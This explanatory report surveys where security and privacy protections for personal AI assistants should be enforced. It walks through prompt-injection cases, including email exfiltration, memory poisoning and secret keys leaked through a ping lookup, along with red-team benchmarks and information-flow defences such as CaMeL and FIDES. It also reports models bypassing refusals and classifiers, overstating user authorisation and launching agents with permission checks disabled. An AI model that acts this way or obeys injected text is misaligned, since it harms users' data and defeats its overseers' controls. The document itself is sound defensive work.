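# Where security and privacy guarantees for personal AI assistants must be enforced: model, application, protocol or operating system

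## What an assistant can reach and what a guarantee is

A personal AI assistant is a language model that calls tools in a loop to do tasks with one person's data, accounts and devices. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like search a mailbox, send a message, open a web page or save a file. Meta launched an assistant of this kind, Muse, in September 2026, and OpenAI has a rival line called dots. Schenck (2026) reported in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* that Muse drafts and sends email and looks for deals once the user has authorised the job. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, it runs on a dedicated virtual machine with its own browser, works across the apps a person uses daily and learns from their conversations.

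An assistant with more access can do more for its user, but a single mistake can also do more harm. Access to a mailbox alone is often enough to reset the passwords of its owner's other accounts. Researchers and companies broadly agree that this access needs protection, but disagree about where that protection must be enforced: in the model, in the application around it, in the protocols that connect services, or in the operating system underneath.

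### The tool loop

By itself the model only turns text into more text. The rest is the job of the runtime, the ordinary program around the model. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a user who wants everything in recent emails about some event boiled down to a summary in a text file. A run of that task goes roughly like this:

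1. The runtime assembles the input. It joins the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from memory and the user's request into one long text.
2. The model processes that text and produces output. The output may be a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, for instance a mail search with a search phrase.
3. The runtime executes the call, using credentials that the user handed over earlier.
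4. The runtime adds the result, here the text of the matching emails, to the input and runs the model again.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, with further calls that open messages and write the file, until the model produces an answer for the user and no new call.
6. The runtime may save something to memory, such as a preference the user mentioned, and put it into the input the next time.

Memory, stored instructions and settings together make up the assistant's self-state, the material it keeps and later acts on.

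In this design the model can only request an action, such as opening a file or logging in to a service, and ordinary code carries out the request or refuses it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, calls the point where code does this the action boundary. It covers file access, commands, network traffic and changes to stored state.

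### Prompt injection

At step 4, text that a stranger wrote enters the same input as the user's request. The model receives both as a single stream of tokens (word fragments), and nothing in the stream reliably marks who wrote which part. Older systems solved a similar problem by separating instructions from data. A processor can mark a region of memory as non-executable, so that nothing stored there runs as a program. A database can take a query as a fixed template with slots for users' values. A runtime can imitate this separation by putting delimiters around an email and telling the model to treat the contents as data, but this protection depends on the model following that instruction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that persistent attackers have kept finding ways past such delimiters.

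Prompt injection is text in material the assistant reads that makes the model follow someone other than the user. In case A, an attacker sends the user an email containing a request that the assistant find the user's tax return and send it to an address the user doesn't know. The next morning, the user asks for a summary of new mail. The runtime fetches the messages, the model produces a file search and then a call to the mail tool, and the mail tool sends the tax return to that address. The attack requires no password and no bug in the mail program.

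Forbidding the model to follow anything it finds in retrieved text would break the assistant, because much of that text is legitimately instructive. Tool documentation, for example, is useless unless it changes the model's behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an issue in a software project's tracker. The agent discovers that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, as a sensible helper would. They distinguish this from an injection by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. They add that even a model that obeyed no embedded commands would remain open to influence. If a tool's description contains poisoned examples of how to use it, the model may copy their arguments into its own calls.

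An injection lasts when it gets into the assistant's self-state, such as its memory. The same paper describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which an instruction planted on a website or in a document got into the app's memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained their text.

### A failure with no attacker

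In case B nobody is trying to trick anyone. The user has put the assistant in charge of selling a second-hand item online. A buyer asks where to collect it, and the assistant gives out the user's home address. (Muse did this to a seller in Toronto, as Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reported.)

Case A is a security failure and Case B is a privacy failure. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses "security" for the techniques that control who may use or modify a computer and the information in it. It uses "privacy" for a person's socially defined ability to determine whether, when and to whom information about them is released. In Case A, an outsider gained the use of the user's files and mail account, and the user's privacy suffered only as a result. In Case B, the buyer had no access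 to anything and asked an ordinary question. The assistant used only access the user had given it, but the address still went to someone who should not have had it at that point.

It is hard to say what makes such a disclosure wrong, because people who sell things from home do tell buyers where they live. The most developed answer is contextual integrity, the view that privacy means information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, contrasts this with the idea of privacy as secrecy, since many flows of information are appropriate. A norm in her theory has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the information type, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). All five must be specified before anyone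 can judge the flow.

In case B the subject is the user, the sender is the assistant acting for the user, the recipient is a stranger in the role of buyer, and the information type is a home address. These all fit a private sale, but the message violates the transmission principle. Most sellers would expect to release the address themselves, after they have agreed to a pickup and know when they will be home. The same message to the same buyer would have been fine if the user had confirmed it first. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the information type determines what the assistant should share. An assistant that books a medical appointment may need to pass on the user's medical history but should not disclose the user's finances.

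Failures like case B are common in tests. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) evaluated 15 agents that operate email, calendars and to-do lists, and 12 of them leaked inappropriate information in more than half of the scenarios. Some pulled in items that were merely next to the relevant one on the screen. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports similar lapses by the open-source assistant OpenClaw. In one, the assistant disclosed a covert investigation to the employee whose severance it was handling, although vaguer wording would have been enough for the task. A filter for names, numbers and keywords typically misses such leaks because the sensitive information is implied by the sentence.

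### What each layer has to work with

A layer is a level of the system where a rule can be enforced. The four layers (model, application, protocol and operating system) differ in the information available to a check and in what the check can stop.

| Layer | Information available to a check | What the check can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with its training and prompts | The meaning of the whole input: request, emails, file contents | Its own output, by declining to produce a call |
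| Application (the runtime) | Each tool call with its arguments, and the source of each piece of input | Any tool call, before it runs |
| Protocol between services | Each request and the credentials that come with it | Requests that the credentials do not cover |
| Operating system and hardware | Processes, files and network connections | File reads, program starts and connections, whichever program attempts them |

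Case A looks different in each row. The model's input contains a stranger's request for a tax document, which would alarm any attentive reader. The runtime receives a call to the mail tool with a recipient and an attachment. At the protocol layer, the mail provider receives a well-formed request with the user's valid credential. The operating system registers a process that reads a file it has permission to read and then opens an encrypted connection to the mail provider, as it routinely does.

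Lower layers have less information about what an action means, but they enforce rules more firmly and cover more of what the assistant does. An operating system that denies a process access to a folder will do so even if an email has persuaded the assistant to try to open the folder, and it will also block a script that the assistant wrote and launched outside the runtime's usual tools. Christodorescu and colleagues connect this loss of meaning to the semantic gap, an old problem in computer security. A rule about clicks and keystrokes is brittle because the same click can mean many different things, and there may be no lower-level mechanism that can enforce a rule about intentions.

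### A guarantee is different from a low failure rate

A guarantee here means a property that holds whatever the model outputs, as long as certain stated components work correctly. Those components are called the trusted computing base, and the rule they enforce is called the policy. Guarantees rely on deterministic enforcement, which means that ordinary code rather than a model makes the check, and it gives the same answer for the same input.

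Suppose instead that a model screens incoming mail and catches 99 hostile messages out of 100. If each message is an independent try, an attacker who sends 100 of them gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 messages, the probability exceeds 99%. Assuming independence also favors the defender, because real attackers learn from what fails. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that attackers can search for inputs that look harmless and still cause a violation, so an average over a test set is a poor guide to how the model will handle the inputs an attacker chooses. The average is much more informative in case B, because buyers who ask for an address are not looking for phrasing that breaks the assistant. Halving the error rate there would roughly halve the number of unwanted visitors.

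By contrast, a fixed rule in the runtime can block attachments to any address outside the user's contacts unless the user confirms. In case A, this rule stops the tax return from being sent even if the attacker completely controls the model's output. For this to work, the code must be correct, every route by which a file can leave must pass through it, and the assistant must be unable to change the contact list, since injected text could otherwise cause it to add the attacker as a contact first. The policy must also be the right one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this last condition as an open research problem, since a policy can be enforced perfectly and still not capture what the user wanted. The attachment rule does nothing for case B, where the address is sent as a line in a chat message.

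Testing cannot turn a low failure rate into a guarantee. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it had "tiger teams" try to break into existing systems. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports that every known team had succeeded. It adds that a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown, because the result depends on who happened to be on the team.

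### The reference monitor

Anderson proposed to build systems around a component whose correctness people could establish directly. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The study set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the monitor, the monitor's answers are worthless.
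- It must always be invoked. Any program that gets to skip the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

A Honeywell system of the time shows how demanding these requirements are. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended the check whenever the operating system's supervisor program ran on the user's behalf, which breaks the second requirement. The supervisor itself could not qualify as the monitor, because with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

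A language model would make a worse monitor because it is larger and easier to tamper with, since the text it has to judge can change its judgement. This is why the systems-security camp treats the model as untrusted, as Anderson treated the malicious user's program. The monitor has to be ordinary code, in the runtime or below it.

Saltzer and Schroeder added design principles, two of which recur throughout the debate about assistants. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority may have changed since. Least privilege means that every program and user has only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. In case A the job was to summarise new mail, which required neither access to the tax folder nor the power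 to send. If the assistant had lacked both during that job, the injection would have had nothing to exploit.

A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. This is difficult for an assistant because its job changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a typical agent has the same access to all its tools whatever the task. Coarse permissions also leave gaps. The coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data out, but let `ping` run without it. An instruction hidden in a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them into the name of a server to ping. The lookup of that name sent the keys to the attacker.

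### The confused deputy

Access checks can all work as designed and still allow an action that should have been blocked. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in the compiler's own directory, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write to that file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

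Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to specify which authority it was using for a given write. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each name a file and grant the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would have to supply one for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

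In case A the assistant is the deputy. The user gave it the authority to read the tax return and send mail, but the instruction to do so came from the email, and the resulting request passes every check the mail provider can make. Hardy's compiler wrote each file from a known place in its code, so a programmer could attach the right token to each write. A language model has no such place, because its output may depend on anything in its input. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that, for now, the only safe assumption is that the output depends on all of the input.

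## Protection inside the model: training, prompts and monitoring

Systems-security researchers distrust the model because any part of its input can change its output. Supporters of protection inside the model argue that the same input gives it the best chance of telling a sensible action from a harmful one, because no other component receives the user's request, the emails and the files together.

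### The case for the model

Case B, in which the assistant gave a seller's home address to a buyer, shows why protection inside the model is attractive. A rule that permits sharing home addresses would have allowed the leak, but a rule that blocks it would also stop the assistant from ordering a parcel. Whether to share the address depends on whether the buyer and seller have agreed on a pickup, and a model can use the ordinary language of their chat to judge that. Unlike an access rule, it can also name only the neighbourhood and ask the user before sharing the rest.

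A rule can also forbid only actions that its writer thought of, and an assistant that writes scripts and works through unfamiliar websites will do things nobody listed. Training can carry over to such cases, though not completely. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI built after it finished training the model. Each run starts just after a safety check has refused an action. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In a similar test, where the obstacle was a warning or an access error, Astra still looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, down from 64% for Sol.

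Another argument for protection inside the model is practical, since mail providers, websites and operating systems can stay as they are, and a better model improves every product built on it. OpenAI calls alignment (training a model to behave as intended) "the primary lever" against misbehaviour by its models, with monitoring as a further layer. It approved its always-on assistants, dots, for launch while still working on known vulnerabilities. Google takes a similar approach with Gemini in its Workspace office programs, combining continual improvement of the model's resistance with defences in the application. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 that any agent that can both read private data and act for its user remains exposed to injection.

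### Rules in the prompt and the ranking of sources

The simplest protection is a passage in the developer's standing instructions. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that tells them when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase or certain messages. OpenAI tested its models with and without the policy in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions, look-alike files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. The policy cut the rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, whose rate of data leaks did not fall (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it, which suggests that training matters more than the wording of the prompt.

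A written rule helps only if the model gives it more weight than later text that contradicts it. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's rules first, the user's request second, and text that arrives through a tool last. They train the model on conversations in which these conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked source. Marks that show the source of each piece of input have the same weakness as delimiters around an email, because the model has learned to follow them but can still ignore them.

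OpenAI reports that Astra withstands 99.99% of test attacks in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions, and 99.79% of test attacks hidden in third-party content. Attacks in third-party content are probably harder to resist because the model has to let some of that content, such as tool documentation, guide what it does.

### Training against an automated attacker

Both of those figures come from tests with GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* explains that OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with each other. In outline, GPT-Red hides an instruction in an email or web page, and the defending model works on an ordinary task that involves that text. If the defender obeys the instruction, GPT-Red earns a reward and the defender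 gets a penalty. The defender must also finish the task, since otherwise it could stay safe by refusing everything.

Google DeepMind (2025) uses a form of training it calls model hardening. It fine-tuned Gemini on realistic scenarios in which an automated attacker planted instructions aimed at sensitive information, so that the model would ignore them and carry on with the user's request. One test used an attack that repeatedly rewrites its text, dropping versions that fail and refining those that show promise. In an email scenario, SecurityWeek reported, this attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and still succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

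A model trained to resist one attacker may still be vulnerable to another that uses different methods. Astra's 99.79% was measured against an attacker related to the one used in its training. Its results are worse against attacks developed outside the company, as the benchmarks below show.

### Classifiers and second opinions

Developers also use smaller classifiers to check what goes into and comes out of the main model. Anthropic runs what it calls probes on tool results to flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Its coding agent, Claude Code, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both.

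Such filters can make attacks much less likely to succeed. In late 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones.

Two filters that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred only if their mistakes were unrelated. An attacker can try to write a message that gets past both. If the email in case A seems to come from the user's accountant, its text looks like normal business, and so does sending a tax return to that address.

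Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out that a small guard model can miss an instruction wrapped in a puzzle or a role-play that the larger main model understands and follows. A guard as capable as the main model would catch more, but it would make every request slower and more expensive.

OpenAI's Auto-review is a second model that checks certain commands when they would run outside a sandbox, an environment that limits what a process can reach. If it classifies a command as unsafe, it blocks the command and sends the first model an instruction not to try anything similar. To test the version for dots, OpenAI took records of its employees' dots at work and edited them so that some action was no longer allowed, for instance by deleting the sentence in which the user had permitted it. The test used 30 edited records in each of six categories. Auto-review did somewhat worse where it was unclear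 whether the user had authorised the action.

That weakness matters because a reviewer that relies on the model's account of what the user wanted could approve something the user did not authorise. While monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards, Anthropic found rare cases in which it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases, it launched helper agents with the permission checks switched off. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task.

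### Case A with every protection switched on

Suppose the assistant in case A has all of these protections. The mail tool returns the message with the request for the tax return, and a probe may flag it. If the probe misses it, the model has still been trained to put the user's instructions above an email's. The user asked only for a summary, so a well-trained model will mention the odd request there and leave the file alone. If the model is fooled, the confirmation policy still requires it to ask before sending anything sensitive, although a fooled model may ignore that too. Finally, a reviewer can compare the outgoing message with the user's request and find that the user never asked for an attachment.

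A crude email attack will almost certainly fail somewhere along this path. The danger arises when the user has said "deal with whatever is in my inbox" and the attacker poses as someone the user does business with, because each judge then has a plausible reason to let the action through. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

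### What the published tests measured

The most comparable figures come from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write injections against leading models. For the version that Anthropic reports, Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models. These attacks cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and control of a computer through its screen, with goals such as stealing private data, deleting data or making a payment. The attack set is fixed, so nobody adapts an attack to the model under test.

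| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

With a single attempt, the rate for Fable 5.1 is 0.1%. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had 1,810 attacks, and each company tested with its own mix of safeguards, so small differences between the companies' results mean little. The Gemini figure comes from a competitor's document. In June 2026, VentureBeat found no injection results in Google's own publications on the Gemini 3 models.

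An average also hides differences in risk between ways of using the model. No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in the tool-use scenarios, but the attacks' success rate was 4.1% when the model controlled a computer through the screen. This is a problem for personal assistants, which often have to use websites that they can only access that way.

The result depends heavily on which attacks are in the set. In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 2.0% on this benchmark after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. By September the figure for the same model was 4.8%, but the reported benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the test conditions had changed slightly. Anthropic reports only on models that the competitions did not target, because attackers tailor their attacks to the targeted models, which then score worse. This makes the comparison fairer, but the 1.0% for Fable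 5.1 is therefore based on attacks written for other models.

Attacks can succeed far more often when they are tailored to a specific defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tuned attacks to each of 12 defences against injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). Most of these defences were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

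Newer models have done much better against attackers that adapt. Digital Applied (2026) gives Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario: 0.41% succeeded against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's tests of dots come closest to case A. OpenAI gave a version of GPT-Red the assistant's confirmation policy, its task and descriptions of its tools. GPT-Red then wrote emails meant to make the assistant disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. In one test, the assistant received 500 emails per run, 166 of them hostile. None of the 16,600 hostile emails sent over 100 runs succeeded. In another test, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote a single email based on the assistant's responses. None of its 2,638 attempts across 100 such chains succeeded.

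Zero successes in 100 chains is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove the true rate is zero. If each chain counts as one independent campaign, the chance of success per campaign could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). Human testers, who are less predictable than GPT-Red, found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. The remaining attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several apps.

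### What happens when attackers keep trying

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This gives the earlier figure of 63% for 100 attempts at p = 1%. At p = 0.1%, 100 attempts give about 10%, and the attacker needs 1,000 to reach 63%. In general, the chance reaches roughly 63% when n is 1/p. A model that is ten times as robust therefore forces the attacker to send ten times as many emails, which is a real but modest gain when email is nearly free.

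Attack success rates often rise more slowly over repeated attempts than the formula for independent attempts predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that "very strong" attacks on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within 100. Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern when it controls a screen. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, which would make success practically certain by the 200th attempt if attempts were independent. The actual success rate by then was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

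The likely reason is that scenarios differ. Suppose there are ten scenarios, nine in which the attack can never work and one in which it works half the time. The average success rate per attempt is 5%, so the formula gives a 99.4% chance of success within 100 attempts. But the attack can succeed only in the one weak scenario, where a few attempts are usually enough, so the true figure is 10%.

Attack attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. Attackers learn from their failures, and because many users share the same model, an attack that works on one assistant will probably work on others. Anthropic illustrates this with an email sent to a thousand inboxes. An attacker can also subscribe to the assistant, practise on a private copy, and send the victim only the version that works. The victim's provider then never sees the many failures that might have given the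 attacker away.

### Can injection be solved?

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be eliminated in the way that SQL injection can. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Fixed query templates prevent this because a database engine treats commands and stored values differently. A language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and training, source marks and detectors are attempts to add one.

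David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to focus mainly on ordinary code that limits what a fooled model can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

The laboratories largely accept that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and OpenAI admitted this in December 2025, as The Decoder noted. Lang (2026), in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that OpenAI now views injection much like the tricks that con artists play on employees. Companies let employees handle money and confidential files even though employees can be deceived. They manage the risk by training people, checking unusual requests and accepting some losses. By the same reasoning, an assistant only has to be reliable enough for the job.

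This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but David C does not demand it. He shows that the model contains no hard barrier, not how often attacks succeed, and later tests suggest that the rate can become very low. But the comparison with employees is flawed, because a con artist who deceives one clerk has to start again with the next, while thousands of copies of a model share the same weakness.

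Whether the risk is small enough depends on how many attacks arrive and how much damage a successful one can do. Suppose a user receives one competent attack a week and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year is about 5%. Many people would accept that risk for an assistant that orders lunch, but few would for one that holds their tax returns and can reset their passwords. A provider with a million such users would have about 50,000 victims a year.

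### When there is no attacker

Most of the protections above don't help in case B. The buyer's question about where to collect the item contains no planted instruction for a probe to flag, and it doesn't conflict with anything the user said. An action classifier wouldn't flag the reply either, because it looks like an ordinary answer from a seller to a buyer. The only remaining protections are the model's own judgement and any confirmation policy the developer wrote that covers home addresses.

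That judgement has improved quickly. In OpenAI's workplace tests with the confirmation policy in place, the rate of unauthorised messages to outsiders was 8.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.4% for Astra. But an assistant that keeps running also has to remember which information belongs to which job. OpenAI tested this by giving dots a series of related tasks in one persistent environment, where the limits on what the assistant could do often changed without anyone telling it. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs included a moderate overstep, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, which a personal assistant may handle in a morning, the share was 19.7%. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, and it describes the oversteps as things a reasonable user might not strongly object to. Giving a buyer a home address too early could easily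 be one of these.

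## Protection by fixed rules in the application

Even if a model resists 999 out of 1,000 malicious emails, its user can't predict which one will succeed. Designers of application-layer protection therefore assume that an attacker will eventually control the model's output, and they use ordinary code in the runtime to allow or block each tool call.

The application's runtime is well placed to apply fixed rules because it holds the user's original request, the exact tool call with its arguments, and a record of which tool returned each piece of text. It can enforce a rule like "never send a private file to an address that came from an email", and no wording in the email can change the code that enforces it.

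### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. Ordinary code, called the controller, passes material between them.

When the privileged model requests the latest email, the controller fetches it, stores it under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can then request a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the answer as `$VAR2` and displays it to the user on request. An instruction hidden in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which has no means of carrying it out. Willison allowed one exception, in which the quarantined model may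 return a category from a fixed list to the privileged model, because code can check that the answer is on the list.

Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another gap, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to extract the address and send the document. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and a line planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the document goes to the attacker.

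### CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers closed this gap in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. Its privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python before either model reads anything untrusted. A custom interpreter runs the program and records, for every value, which sources it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A value computed from other values inherits their records.

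Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their records and returns "allow" or "deny". The policy for sending mail might require that the user already trusts the recipient's address. An address extracted from the meeting notes fails this check unless it matches a known contact. If it fails, the assistant can ask the user.

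The design also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own device. The company that hosts the large model then receives the request but none of the emails.

### The algebra of labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, put this record-keeping into a formal system called FIDES, developed at Microsoft. Each value x carries an information-flow label with two parts:

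ℓ(x) = (i, R)

Here i is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and R is the set of people who may read x. When code or a model computes z from x and y, the label of z is the join of their labels:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The join of two labels is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. So if z combines x and y, it is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are the people on both lists, R(x) ∩ R(y). If the user and the accountant may read one message, and the user and the bank may read another, then only the user may read a summary of the two. Mixing data never makes a label less strict, and the order of mixing doesn't matter. FIDES labels a language model's output with the join of all its input labels, because there is no reliable way to tell which parts of the input influenced the output.

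Two rules use these labels:

- **Trusted action:** a call that changes something may go ahead only if the decision to make it is trusted, along with every argument that the policy says must be trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** a call that sends data d to a set of recipients P may go ahead only if P ⊆ R(d), meaning that every recipient is among the permitted readers.

Once an ordinary agent has read one untrusted email, everything it produces is untrusted, and the first rule blocks every consequential call for the rest of the task. To avoid this, FIDES uses Willison's idea of hiding data from the planning model in variables, but only when the data would make the label of the planner's input stricter. The planner can still pass the variable to a tool or query a quarantined model about it.

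FIDES can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answer. To find out whether an email contains a meeting request, the planner needs only a yes or no. An attacker who controls the email can then pass only one bit to the planner, which is too little to carry an instruction. The attacker can still falsify the answer, so a policy may allow it to influence a calendar entry but not a payment.

FIDES's labels follow data that the assistant copies or transforms, but they do not stop people from drawing conclusions from the assistant's behaviour. If an assistant writes to a specialist clinic only when a test result is positive, the message's arrival reveals the result. Costa and colleagues accepted this gap because closing it would block almost any outgoing call after the assistant had read something private.

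### Case A, line by line

In case A a stranger's email asks for the user's tax return, but the user asked only for a summary of new mail. The planner receives only the user's request and writes something like this:

```
mail    = get_new_mail()
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these messages", mail)
show_user(summary)
```

On the first line, the runtime fetches the messages and labels them untrusted. Each message has its sender and the user as permitted readers, so the user is the only permitted reader that messages from different senders share. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the attacker's instruction and may well try to follow it, but it can only return text, which inherits the mail's label. On the third line, the interpreter confirms that the user is a permitted reader and displays the summary. The program contains no file search and no call to the mail tool, so the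 email cannot make it find or send the tax return.

The attack is more dangerous when the task itself involves sending the file. Suppose the user says, "Send my tax return to my accountant at the address in her last email", and the attacker has sent a message that appears to come from her. The program is now:

```
msg  = find_last_mail("accountant")
addr = ask_quarantined("Which address does she give?", msg)
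doc  = read_file("tax_return.pdf")
send_mail(to=addr, attachment=doc)
```

| Value | Content | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `msg` | The forged email | No | User, attacker |
| `addr` | The attacker's address | No | User, attacker |
| `doc` | The tax return | Yes | User, accountant |

The final call fails both rules because the recipient's address is untrusted and the attacker is not a permitted reader of the tax return. The interpreter stops and can ask the user about this specific address. If the email had been genuine and had given the accountant's known address, the permitted-flow rule would have let the file through. All of this depends on someone having written the correct list of readers for the tax return.

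### Case B needs a stricter rule

In case B the assistant is selling an item for the user, and a buyer asks where to collect it. Reader lists solve part of this problem, because they can allow a home address to be shared with some recipients but not others. If the permitted readers are the user and a parcel company, the assistant can order a delivery without asking the user but cannot give the buyer the address.

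*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool send data if the call satisfies either of the two rules. This is sensible against attackers, because the user can have a file sent to somebody new but injected text can't. But case B has no attacker. If the planner decides from the user's request alone to tell buyers the address, that decision counts as trusted, and the address goes out. To prevent the leak, the policy for home addresses must always require a permitted flow, even when the decision is trusted.

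A strict flow rule can block harmless replies. Suppose the quarantined model drafts its answers from the listing and the user's profile, which contains the address. Every draft inherits the profile's restricted list of readers, so the rule can block even a reply that says only "Yes, it's still available". To avoid this, the program has to draft ordinary replies from the listing alone and fetch the address in a separate step.

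The buyer should become a permitted reader once the user has confirmed a pickup with them. A CaMeL policy checks one call at a time, which makes conditions on the order of events awkward to express. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT, an extension that handles such conditions. It translates the program into a finite set of states and checks every path through them before any tool runs. One of their rules for security teams forbids an agent to disconnect a computer from the network until it has called a confirmation tool. A similar rule could forbid sending the address until the user has confirmed the pickup. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planner, which can repair the program.

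### Fewer questions: PRUDENTIA and GAAP

When a call is blocked, the assistant can ask the user instead of ending the task. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because the protected agents could never ask for help, while the unprotected agents acted without any approval. Real products ask before consequential actions, so a good protection system should reduce how often they ask.

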